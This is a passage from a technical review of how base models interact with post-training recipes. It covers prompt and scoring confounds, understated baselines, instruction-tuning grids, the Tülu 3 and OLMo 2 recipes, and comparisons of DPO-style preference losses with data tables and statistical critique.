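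Treating 68.8 as the model's true starting score would go too far, because that score was partly luck. Shao and colleagues note that other randomly picked prompts don't always help. A post-trained model might also improve with a different prompt. A gain measured with the default prompt combines the effect of learning mathematics with the effect of overcoming a prompt that suits the base badly. If one base is this sensitive to prompts and another is not, the second effect alone will create an interaction. In a blog post about the result, the Spurious Rewards team point out that papers using different prompts report different baselines for the same model.

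To expose the problem, researchers should print the complete text that reaches each model, including the markers. They should then test every base and post-trained model with several prompts, and choose each model's main prompt using questions outside the test set. Using each model's own template is a form of equal tuning, while using one plain template for all models is a form of identical settings, so researchers need to report which they did.

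### Context length

A model's context length is the number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both the question and the answer. Qwen2.5-Math models support only about 4,000 tokens. Reasoning models often write far more than that before answering, so a recipe that trains on their long traces will not fit within the context length of these bases as released.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, dealt with this when they trained five Qwen models on such traces. Models of this type encode a token's position by rotating parts of its internal vector, and a parameter called rope_theta controls how fast the angles grow with position. Ding and colleagues raised it to 1,000,000 on the two Qwen2.5-Math bases, which slows the rotation so that distant positions produce less unfamiliar angles. This is a sensible fix,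 but it means that two of the five models received an extra modification. (One of the others was an instruction-tuned model and not a base.)

Without the extension, the training program cuts off the end of each long trace, so the model trains on reasoning that never reaches an answer. A short limit at test time is also harmful. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) found in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that reducing the number of tokens a model may write lowered scores, especially on problems with long solutions. Their main comparison allowed most models 32,768 tokens but the Qwen2.5-Math models only 4,096, because of their architecture. A weak score for Qwen2.5-Math after distillation could therefore reflect the shorter limit.

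If a large share of training examples or test outputs stop exactly at the context limit, the base's context window may be too short for the recipe. Researchers should report both shares for every base. If they extend a base's context window, they should test the extended version before post-training, because the extension itself may change the score.

### Instruction data already in the base

Mid-training often includes instructions and worked answers, so some bases have already been through part of the recipe. Suppose base A was trained on a million instructions in mid-training and base B on none. Supervised fine-tuning will probably add little to A and a lot to B. This interaction is real, but it doesn't show that A's pretraining made it resistant to instruction tuning.

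Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba calls a base model, is a likely case. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes evidence that the model's training included synthetic instruction data made with mathematical tools. Part of the evidence is that the model stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in common benchmark questions. The data may also have included versions of the test questions, which is a separate problem.

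Before any post-training, the ordinary Qwen2.5 base with 1.5 billion parameters scores 3.3 on MATH-500 under the standard conditions of Hochlehnert and colleagues, and Qwen2.5-Math at the same size scores 51.7. The instruction-tuned version of the ordinary model scores 57.5, and instruction tuning is unlikely to have supplied all of the mathematics behind that score. Much of the gap between the two bases therefore probably lies in whether they respond to a question by solving it and stopping.

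A base model trained on instruction data tends to answer in the chat format, end its turn and put its answer where the prompt asks, even before post-training. Researchers can count how often each base does these things. If the developer has released a checkpoint from before mid-training, running the recipe on both that checkpoint and the final base gives a more direct test.

### Answer format and strict scoring

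To score a written solution, a program called an answer extractor searches the text for the final answer and compares it with the key. With a strict extractor, as in Li's test of a 3-billion-parameter model, a recipe can raise the score by teaching the model only the answer format.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this matters. He tested public models trained with RLVR on mathematics, along with their bases, on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, and scored the same stored outputs with different extractors. On 500 science questions, the measured gain from RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B was 30.6 points with each of two extractors that read only the box. It was 9.8 points with Lyu's own extractor, which reads a clearly stated answer in the box or in the text, and 1.0 point with one that also accepts letters elsewhere in the text. With an extractor that looks for a line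 beginning "Answer:", the RLVR model scored 1.8 points lower than its base.

Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, the average reported gain was 22.5 points, but only 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor. So 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses independently. The base models mostly stated their answers in ordinary sentences, and RLVR taught them to use the box.

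On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base, however, only 2.1% of the gain came from format, because that base already boxed nearly every answer when asked. The same strict extractor thus inflated the gain on smaller bases but barely affected it on a larger one, a difference that could be mistaken for an effect of scale. The larger model also had a different recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate size. Lyu doesn't claim that his 82% applies to the developers' published scores, since the developers used other prompts and at least one group used a more lenient extractor. The problem also seems smaller on the kind of question the models trained on. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both bases and trained models boxed at least 96% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could read.

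Re-scoring won't catch every effect of format. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a reward for any answer the scoring program could read, right or wrong. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0 to 65.0, against 73.6 with a reward for correct answers. When another language model judged the untrained model's outputs, counting correct answers whether or not they were boxed, the score was almost unchanged at 35.8. Presumably most of the unboxed outputs contained no correct answer, perhaps because they went off track before reaching one. A lenient extractor can't recover these missing answers, so it is also worth training a control model on format alone.

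Scores also vary with test conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, could move scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different hardware moved one score by 8 points on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions. They recommend using at least ten seeds on tests that small, and tuning the temperature separately for each model, which extends equal tuning from training to testing.

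### Understated starting scores

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They compared the starting scores in each paper with the scores in Qwen's official releases or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' standardised tests. In most of the papers, the starting model's score was much too low. In several cases, the model's reported score after training was lower than its standardised score before training. Chandak and colleagues attribute the low starting scores to prompts, answer parsing, temperature and token limits.

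Two of the seven were *Spurious Rewards* and the one-example paper by Wang and colleagues. These are their MATH-500 scores beside the standardised ones.

| Paper | Starting model | Start, as reported | Start, standardised | After RLVR, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues, correct rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.5 |
| Shao and colleagues, random rewards | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 |
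| Wang and colleagues, one example | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 64.3 | 79.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, one example | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 51.7 | 73.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, one example | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.2 | 3.3 | 43.6 |

Measured from the standardised starting score, the gain from correct rewards falls from 29.1 points to 14.2, and the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 to 6.5. Published baselines for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are even higher. *Compass-Thinker-7B Technical Report* (2025) reports a score of 69.0.

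However, these subtractions compare scores measured under different conditions. The conditions that raised the starting score might have raised the final score too, and Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without retesting the trained models. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and other models that developers had trained from it. Three of the trained models scored between 76.5 and 79.4, 12 to 15 points above the base. So reinforcement learning does seem to improve this base on MATH-500, by about half as much as the base's score with the default prompt would suggest.

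Some of what remains may not need training either. When Wang and colleagues put one solved problem in the prompt of the 7B model before RLVR, it scored 75.4, compared with 79.2 after RLVR on that problem. With the same prompt, the 1.5B model scored 59.0, compared with 72.8 after RLVR. The choice of example mattered a lot, since the 7B model scored 54.0 with the first of Qwen's own examples.

The size of the error also depends on the base. The reported starting scores were 13 to 16 points too low for the Qwen2.5-Math models but almost exactly right for the ordinary 1.5B model. In a grid of gains, this would exaggerate how much RLVR helps the math bases compared with the ordinary one. Comparing two recipes on the same base avoids this problem.

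### Confounds and checks

| Confound | Symptom | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen on one base | A recipe fails on other bases at its published learning rate | Plot score against learning rate for every cell; rerun the best setting with new seeds |
| Tokenizer | Answers that never stop; more examples cut short on one base | Count tokens per example; confirm that each marker is one token |
| Template and system prompt | The starting score jumps when the prompt changes | Print the full prompt; test several prompts before and after training |
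| Context length | Training examples or outputs end exactly at the limit | Report the share cut off; test any extended base before training |
| Instruction data in the base | The untrained base already follows the chat format | Count such replies; compare a checkpoint from before mid-training |
| Answer format and scoring | Gains change with the answer extractor | Re-score stored outputs with a second extractor; train a format-only control |
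| Understated starting score | The baseline is far below other published scores for that model | Test the base and the trained model under the same tuned conditions |

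## Crossing instruction-tuning datasets with base models

Supervised fine-tuning on a small dataset takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it hundreds of times. Harada and colleagues needed about half an hour for an average run on 1,000 examples, so they could test a far larger grid of base models and datasets than most groups can with reinforcement learning.

### Ten bases and ten datasets

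Harada and colleagues attempted 1,070 fine-tuning runs, and 1,059 succeeded. They started with twelve base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, four each for English, Chinese and Japanese, but excluded two from most results because of problems in testing. The main analysis crosses the other ten with ten English datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. Three datasets contain general instructions (Alpaca, UltraChat and LIMA), two contain code and two contain mathematics. The other three come from FLAN, a collection that rewrites older language-processing tests as instructions. The researchers measured each fine-tuned model's gain over its base model on twelve benchmarks.

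Some datasets had similar effects on most bases. Alpaca and UltraChat usually raised scores, while FLAN lowered most of them, except on a question-answering test that FLAN covers directly. The mathematics datasets helped mainly with mathematics. Magicoder, a code dataset, helped with code and a wider range of other tests. LIMA, a small set known for its careful selection, helped less than Alpaca or UltraChat.

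To measure how alike the bases were, Harada and colleagues stacked each base's table of gains and applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few patterns that can be combined to reproduce the data. About five patterns explained over 90% of the variance. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds. The stacked table has a row for each pair of base and dataset and a column for each of the twelve benchmarks, so there can't be more than twelve patterns. A few will be enough whenever gains on benchmarks such as MATH and GSM8K rise and fall together, even if each base benefits from different datasets. The correlations between different bases' gains are more direct evidence, and they also suggest broad similarity.

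A base model's main language made surprisingly little difference. Two of the bases were Llama 3 models that other groups had trained further on Chinese or Japanese text, and both responded to the English datasets much as Llama 3 did. So their shared pretraining or architecture seems to matter more here than the later training in another language.

The similarities between datasets' effects varied much more across bases than the relationships between benchmarks did. Two datasets might raise the same benchmarks on one base and different ones on another. Harada and colleagues conclude that datasets can complement each other on one model and conflict on another, but they inferred this from models trained on one dataset at a time, not on mixtures of two. Some of the variation must also be noise, since they apparently ran each combination of base and dataset only once.

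Some of it may also come from the training settings. Harada and colleagues chose the settings in a large search on Llama 3 8B alone and then used them on every base model, which probably favoured Llama 3 and its descendants.

They also mapped 757 of the fine-tuned models according to the probabilities they gave to test text. The models clustered almost perfectly by base and only weakly by dataset. But the bases would have differed in this way before fine-tuning, and 1,000 examples can't be expected to erase the difference. The map therefore tells us that fine-tuned models still resemble their bases, which is compatible with a dataset having the same effect on all of them. (On the three bases where they tried 20,000 examples, there was no consistent improvement over 1,000.)

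### Perplexity as a predictor

The best predictor of a dataset's effect was its perplexity under the base model, which measures how badly the base predicts the text before fine-tuning. For a text of N tokens, where pₜ is the probability the base gives to token t after seeing the earlier ones:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pₜ)

If a base model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity on them is 4. This is the perplexity it would have if each token were one of four equally likely options.

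For many bases and benchmarks, datasets with lower perplexity produced bigger gains. Example length and the similarity in meaning between a dataset and a benchmark predicted gains less well. The correlation between similarity and average gain was only 0.112 and not statistically significant. Harada and colleagues suggest that a base benefits more from text close to what it has already learned, because it has less to learn or unlearn.

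Perplexity is a promising way to explain interactions, because it depends on both the dataset and the base's pretraining, and researchers can calculate it before training anything. But the published correlations don't yet show that it explains them. If FLAN had the highest perplexity and did the most harm on every base, perplexity would predict gains very well within each base, even though the dataset had the same effect everywhere. A better test would check whether a dataset helps a base more than usual when its perplexity on that base is unusually low. To do this, researchers could subtract the row and column averages from both the gains and the log perplexities, then check whether the remainders are correlated.

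Perplexity could also be a proxy for style. Language models wrote much of Alpaca and UltraChat in full sentences that other language models predict easily, while many FLAN answers are very short. The relationship can't hold down to the lowest possible perplexity, because a base model that already predicts every token with certainty has nothing to learn from the text.

### Swapping datasets between two bases

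Itzhak and colleagues used a much smaller grid to test whether cognitive biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. OLMo-7B's developers had instruction-tuned it on Tulu-2, which is mostly conversations, and Google had tuned T5-11B on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues trained both base models on both datasets, which they call cross-tuning. They used LoRA, three seeds per cell and a sample of 350,000 Flan examples, about as many as Tulu-2 has.

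They then measured 32 biases by comparing each model's answers to a neutral prompt and to one designed to bias it. In an anchoring test, for example, the model decides what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. The biasing prompt first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a positive score means the bias expected in humans.

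The 32 scores give each model a position in a 32-dimensional space, so we can measure whether models lie closer to others with the same base or to others with the same dataset. We use the *silhouette score* for this. For one model, let a be its average distance to the other models in its group, and b its average distance to the models in the other group. Its silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), so a model with a = 1.20 and b = 1.35 has a silhouette of 0.11. The score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.

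Itzhak and colleagues calculated the score from the 32 biases and also from about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. They repeated the second analysis on six public models, which other groups had made by fully fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 biases | OLMo and T5, scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenarios |
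|---|---|---|---|
| By base | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base fit better than grouping them by dataset every time. For OLMo and T5, grouping by base was statistically significant in both analyses, while grouping by dataset was significant only for the scenarios. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments.

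### Is pretraining the main source?

All the silhouette scores are small. Across the 32 biases, two models with different bases were on average only 12% further apart than two with the same base. Two models tuned on different datasets were on average 4% further apart than two tuned on the same dataset.

Part of the reason is noise between seeds, which makes all the models differ more and obscures any grouping. On in-group bias, for example, the three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. Itzhak and colleagues published the score for every seed, so we can calculate shares of variance with noise as a fourth component. Summed over the 32 biases, the base accounts for about 20% of the variance, the dataset for 13%, their interaction for 11%, and differences between seeds for 56%. With three seeds per cell, noise alone would give the base, the dataset and their interaction about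 7% each. After subtracting this, the effect of the base is about twice that of the dataset. This supports the conclusion that the base matters more than the dataset, but the dataset's role is more than minor and the role of chance is very large.

The pattern also differs from bias to bias. The base clearly matters for the framing effect, where OLMo averaged 0.52 and 0.47 after the two datasets and T5 averaged 0.13 and 0.11. Negativity bias seems to depend on the dataset instead. It averaged −0.20 and −0.19 on the two bases after Tulu-2, and 0.28 and 0.09 after Flan, although individual seeds varied a lot.

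An effect of the base isn't necessarily an effect of pretraining data, either. T5 has 11 billion parameters and OLMo has 7 billion. T5 also processes the prompt with one network and generates the answer with another, while OLMo uses a single network for both. The fine-tuning differed slightly too. Itzhak and colleagues kept most of each model's original settings, which limited T5's answers to 128 tokens and OLMo's context to 2,048. T5 trained on about 1.0 million examples, counting repeats, and OLMo on 0.7 million. Any of these differences could make models with the same base resemble each other.

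Llama 2 and Mistral are a better-matched pair, since they have similar sizes and architectures. But one research group made all three Mistral models and none of the Llama ones, so grouping the models by base also groups them by who trained them. Six models are also too few for a significance test. There are only ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, so even the best division would have a p-value of 0.1.

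It is also unclear what it would mean for these biases to "originate" in pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues report scores before tuning for three measures. On these, both bases scored close to zero, while the official fine-tuned models scored as high as 0.53. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining creates a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. This may be right, because neither base did much better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so they may have been unable to answer the bias questions coherently enough to show a bias. But the experiment doesn't rule out that the two architectures learned different biases from the same instruction data.

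### Final scores or gains

The choice between final scores and gains matters a great deal in a study of training models to work with tables. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) crossed three models with four public datasets. The models were instruction-tuned versions of OLMo, Mistral and Microsoft's Phi 3, not base models, and each had about 7 billion parameters. The researchers tried eight learning rates on each model and chose the same one for all three. These are the accuracies on WikiTQ, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables, with the gain over the same model before this training in brackets.

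| Training data | OLMo | Mistral | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 27.9 | 29.7 |
| TableLLM | 26.7 (+7.3) | 32.3 (+4.4) | 37.7 (+8.0) |
| TableBench | 34.0 (+14.6) | 37.4 (+9.5) | 34.6 (+4.9) |
| Table-GPT | 16.4 (−3.0) | 25.5 (−2.4) | 30.0 (+0.3) |
| TableLlama | 6.7 (−12.7) | 23.8 (−4.1) | 46.3 (+16.6) |

After training on the TableLLM data, the models scored 26.7, 32.3 and 37.7. Deng and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that the effect of training data depends on the model. But the highest and lowest scores were already 10.3 points apart before training and 11.0 apart afterwards, so the final scores mostly reflect what the models could do beforehand. Ranking the models by gain changes the order and puts Mistral last. In log-odds, OLMo gained the most (0.41), followed by Phi (0.36) and Mistral (0.21).

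It is therefore fair to compare final scores when choosing a model, and gains when measuring what the data added, as long as the starting scores are sound. Some of Harada and colleagues' starting scores may not be, because they tested every base model with the same prompts. Comparing two datasets on the same base model avoids that problem. Training on TableBench gives a score 7.3 points higher than training on TableLLM for OLMo and 5.1 points higher for Mistral, but 3.1 points lower for Phi.

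The TableLlama row shows a much larger reversal, with a loss of 12.7 points on OLMo and a gain of 16.6 on Phi, but this is probably due to the format of the test, which presented tables in HTML. Deng and colleagues also report WikiTQ scores for models trained on this data from a second test, which followed the original TableLlama evaluation. OLMo scored 38.8 on it, Mistral 47.4 and Phi 47.7. Compared with the untuned scores, these would be gains of 19.4, 19.5 and 18.0 points, which are almost identical (though the untuned models may also have done better in the second format). So the data probably taught all three models to answer questions about tables, but only Phi could still do so when the format changed. The base models therefore seem to differ in how well they apply the skill to a new format, rather than in whether they learn it.

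Deng and colleagues found another reversal on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as answering in a given format. Training on any of the four datasets lowered Mistral's score by 21 to 29 points but raised Phi's by 3 to 9. Both models had already been post-trained as assistants, so Mistral may have lost something it learned in its developer's post-training, and the result is therefore weak evidence about pretraining.

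### Moving the Tülu 3 recipe to new bases

All these grids cross base models with single datasets, but the Tülu 3 recipe has several stages. Lambert and colleagues developed it on Llama 3.1, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has since applied it to its own base models. Ai2's *OLMo 2* (2024), which announced the first of these models, reports that the recipe worked without expensive customisation.

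The technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives the details. Ai2 kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR, and most of the SFT data. OLMo 2 isn't meant to be multilingual, so the team tried removing the examples in other languages, but this lowered the average score by about 0.5 points. (The effect may not be real, since three SFT runs listed with identical settings differed by 0.4.)

Ai2 changed the learning rates for OLMo 2. It also replaced the models that wrote responses for the preference data with ones whose licences allow this use, a change unrelated to OLMo 2's pretraining. The most important change was to include responses from early versions of OLMo 2 in the preference data, so that DPO compared the kind of answers the model gives. The same procedure therefore produces different preference data for each base model. For the 1B and 32B versions, Ai2 also filtered the SFT data, removing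 mathematics answers that failed a majority vote and examples that mentioned a knowledge cutoff date.

These are the MATH scores after each stage, with Lambert and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 in the first row.

| Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 13.2 | 14.1 | 20.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3 | 30.3 | 32.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.5 | 35.2 | 39.2 |
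| OLMo 2 32B | 35.9 | 46.8 | 49.7 |

Every stage after SFT raised the score on every base, which is good evidence that the recipe doesn't depend on some peculiarity of Llama 3.1. The size of the gain varied between bases. Most of it came from DPO on the 32B model and from RLVR on the 1B model. However, the 32B model's average over ten tests stayed at 68.8 after RLVR, partly because its safety score fell by 6 points.

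We can't tell from the scores how much the base contributed to these differences. Llama 3.1 8B led OLMo 2 7B by 6.2 points after SFT and by 11.2 at the end. Llama's pretraining may have let it benefit more from DPO, but the two models were also trained with different preference data and learning rates. To separate these explanations, Ai2 would have to run the original recipe unchanged on OLMo 2, or the adapted one on Llama. Running a second complete recipe on the OLMo 2 bases would also help show whether Tülu 3 suits them particularly well or whether any competent recipe would have done as much.

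OLMo 2 is also a fairly easy test, because Ai2 designed both the base and the recipe. Its mid-training data included about 230 million tokens of synthetic math, which Ai2 generated by asking GPT-4o for problems suited to invented personas. Ai2 used the same method to generate part of Tülu 3's SFT data. FLAN instruction data made up 17% of the 7B model's mid-training mix. A base without this preparation might have needed more changes to the recipe. Lambert and colleagues did train Qwen 2.5, another organization's base, on their SFT data, but this tested only the recipe's first stage.

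In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues again used SFT, preference optimization and RLVR for the chat and reasoning models, with new data distilled from a range of leading models. They also released versions that skip the first two stages and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The order of the stages is most of what carried over from Llama 3.1 to Olmo 3, so the scores of the three generations don't form a column of the grid.

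## Comparing preference-optimization algorithms on one base

Preference optimization is only one stage of a recipe such as Tülu 3, but researchers have invented dozens of algorithms for it. They usually compare these algorithms by running each one on the same starting model with the same data. The finished models share their pretraining, tokenizer and chat template, so these can't explain differences in their scores.

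Such an experiment fills one row of the grid, so it can't show whether the algorithms would rank the same way on another base. These studies also rarely start from a base model. Most start from a model that has already been through SFT, and some start from a company's finished assistant.

### The losses

DPO learns from a prompt x, a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l. Its loss for one such pair is:

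L = −ln σ(β[ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))])

- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. Each log ratio therefore measures how much more likely training has made a response.
- β sets how strongly the difference between the two log ratios counts.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

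Before training, both log ratios are 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the bracket becomes ln 4, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. The loss can also fall when both responses become less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls by a larger factor.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) derives this formula. Suppose we want the model π that maximizes reward r minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model π_ref. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. That model gives each response the probability π_ref(y|x)·exp(r/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β ln(π/π_ref) + β ln Z(x). If people prefer y_w to y_l with probability σ(r_w − r_l), the Z terms cancel because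 both responses answer the same prompt. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability, so training needs no separate reward model.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a loss without the reference model:

L = −ln σ((β/|y_w|) ln π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) ln π(y_l|x) − γ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so the loss compares average log-probabilities per token, and γ is the target margin between the winner and the loser. DPO's loss depends on a reference model that isn't used to generate answers, so training can lower the loss without making the winner more likely than the loser. After DPO training, the winner had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

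IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error, which pulls the difference between the log ratios towards a fixed target instead of rewarding ever larger differences. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

### Eight algorithms at four sizes

Li compared SFT, these four preference methods and three versions of GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The starting models were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Including the DPO variants described below, the study's roughly 240 runs cost only about $705 in computing. All runs trained on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. These are the GSM8K test scores under strict scoring. For GRPO, they include only the most successful version, SGRPO.

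| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

Li used full fine-tuning up to 3B and LoRA at 7B. The other two versions of GRPO did worse. One of them, CISPO, scored 0.15 at 0.5B, and its training logs suggest a numerical breakdown.

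At 1.5B, SGRPO finished 19.3 points above SimPO on GSM8K. When Li tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, they scored between 26.50 and 27.04. With 5,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so chance alone could produce that 0.54-point spread, and the methods' order on MATH is not meaningful. Averages on three tests of general reasoning differed by at most 0.47 points. Little of what the models learned about GSM8K carried over to other tests. Li suggests that they mostly learned how to structure their answers.

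### Twenty versions of DPO

Li compared plain DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5B model, using five seeds for each loss. No variant beat plain DPO after correction for multiple tests. ORPO, which adds an SFT term to the loss, came closest. Only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, scoring 11.5 points worse.

The data don't support Li's estimate that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about 1 point, because even without SimPO the averages ranged from 41.7 to 53.9. The experiment did not establish which loss is best, but that doesn't show the losses are equivalent.

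SimPO's result also depends on an unusual setting. Its loss keeps pushing hard to widen the gap in average log-probability between the winning and losing responses until β times that gap exceeds γ. Meng and colleagues used a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.3 to 1.6 in their main experiments, which requires a gap of 0.12 to 0.8 per token. Li lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5, which requires a gap of 5, so a typical token of the winning response would have to be about 150 times as probable as a typical token of the losing one. A β of 0.1 is normal for DPO, which adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, but SimPO averages them. Li says that the variants used their published default settings, but the β listed for SimPO is one-twentieth of the lowest value that Meng and colleagues recommend. The result is therefore weak evidence against SimPO as designed.

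### Does the ranking reverse with size?

SimPO was the worst of the preference methods up to 3B and the best at 7B. To check that LoRA hadn't caused this reversal, Li also trained the 3B model with LoRA. SFT then scored 18.04 and SimPO 6.90, compared with 76.42 and 85.82 at 7B. SFT led SimPO by 11.14 points at 3B and trailed it by 9.40 at 7B, an interaction of about 20.5 points. Because the order reverses, converting the scores to log-odds can't remove the interaction, which Li attributes to model size.

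Formatting is a strong alternative explanation, because the 3B starting model scores 10.7% under strict scoring and 62.9% under flexible scoring, which accepts other answer formats. Li also published flexible scores for the trained models.

| | SFT | SimPO | SFT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, strict | 18.0 | 6.9 | +11.1 |
| 3B, flexible | 44.3 | 40.6 | +3.7 |
| 7B, strict | 76.4 | 85.8 | −9.4 |
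| 7B, flexible | 80.3 | 81.0 | −0.7 |

Under flexible scoring the interaction shrinks to 4.4 points, so formatting may account for about four fifths of the reversal. The remainder is not clearly different from zero, because with GSM8K's 1,319 test questions its standard error is roughly 2.5 points before counting variation between seeds. SimPO also drops from first to fourth of the five methods at 7B under flexible scoring, behind DPO, IPO and KTO. Flexible scoring isn't a perfect measure of reasoning either. SimPO's 7B model scored *lower* under it than under strict scoring, perhaps because the extractor picked up numbers that the model wrote after its answer. Li says that formatting drives the change at 7B, although the paper's abstract attributes it to scale.

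The 3B results are odd in other ways. Under flexible scoring, SFT, DPO and SimPO each left the 3B model 19 to 22 points worse than it started, and worse than the 1.5B model after SFT. So the apparent gain from SFT at 3B came from better formatting, which hid a large loss of accuracy. Li's original full fine-tuning runs at 3B also scored exactly the same as the LoRA runs, 18.04 with SFT and 6.90 with SimPO. This could be a coincidence, but it is worth checking that the LoRA setting took effect. The flexible 3B scores in the table come from the runs Li labels as full fine-tuning.

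The 1.5B model is a better comparison, because the two scoring methods give nearly the same results for it. Under flexible scoring, SFT led SimPO by 12.5 points at 1.5B and trailed by 0.7 at 7B. SimPO's disadvantage therefore seems to disappear in the larger model, at least with these settings, but the evidence that it overtakes SFT is weak.

DPO's reversal against SFT holds up better. Under flexible scoring, SFT led DPO by 5.8 points at 1.5B and trailed it by 4.7 at 7B. But the two methods used different training data. SFT imitated the solutions that come with GSM8K, while the preference methods used pairs of responses that the models generated. GSM8K's solutions might help a model that starts at 31% but add little for one that starts at 76%. The reversal would then come from an interaction between the model and the data, and might have nothing to do with the change in loss.

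We can't learn much about pretraining from these results, because all four starting models are instruction-tuned and belong to one family. The 3B model's trouble with the answer format could come from its pretraining, from Alibaba's post-training recipe or from the test prompt. To separate these causes, Li would have to start from the base models and include at least one other family.

### Seeds that change nothing

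Li's 7B scores have another weakness, caused by the data-ordering bug. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, so the seed often mainly changes the order of the training examples. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which chose that order, has its own seed that defaults to 0, and Li's framework never passed it the run's seed. Runs with different seeds therefore made identical updates to the weights.

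After fixing the bug, Li repeated the 1.5B experiments with SFT and the four preference methods. The order of the methods stayed much the same, but SimPO's score fell from 43.4 to an average of 38.7, and all three new runs scored below the old figure. Li also repeated some of the 3B runs, but none at 7B. The two seeds per method at 7B are thus one run counted twice, and the reported standard deviations of 0.0 don't measure noise. LoRA normally starts one of its two matrices from random numbers, so identical LoRA runs suggest that the seed didn't control that step either.

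The bug also casts doubt on the comparison of 20 losses. According to Li, for 12 of them, the final training loss was exactly the same across all five seeds. Yet the test scores for all 20 vary between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 5.1 points. The models always chose the most probable token in these tests, so identical models should have given identical answers. The p-values depend on this variation, and its source is unclear.

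An exact tie is the easiest warning sign to spot, because two independent runs will rarely get the same number of 1,319 questions right, and three almost never will. Researchers can catch the problem before using much compute by saving the example IDs from the first few batches and comparing them across seeds. They can also compare the loss at each step and a checksum of the final weights. If any of these match for different seeds, the runs aren't independent. The fix is to pass the run's seed to the sampler and every other component that makes random choices.

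### Is anything better than DPO?

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs. They started from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma models that had already been fine-tuned for the task. Most of the runs were for tuning, since they tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm. A 7-billion-parameter judge model then compared the responses of each algorithm's best model with the starting model's on 200 prompts.

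DPO won 69% of these comparisons both on summaries of Reddit posts and on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. Only GRPO did better on summaries, with 75%, and no method did better on the other test. With 200 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time, so we can't rank the leading methods. This version of DPO collected new preferences during training, whereas Li's used a fixed set.

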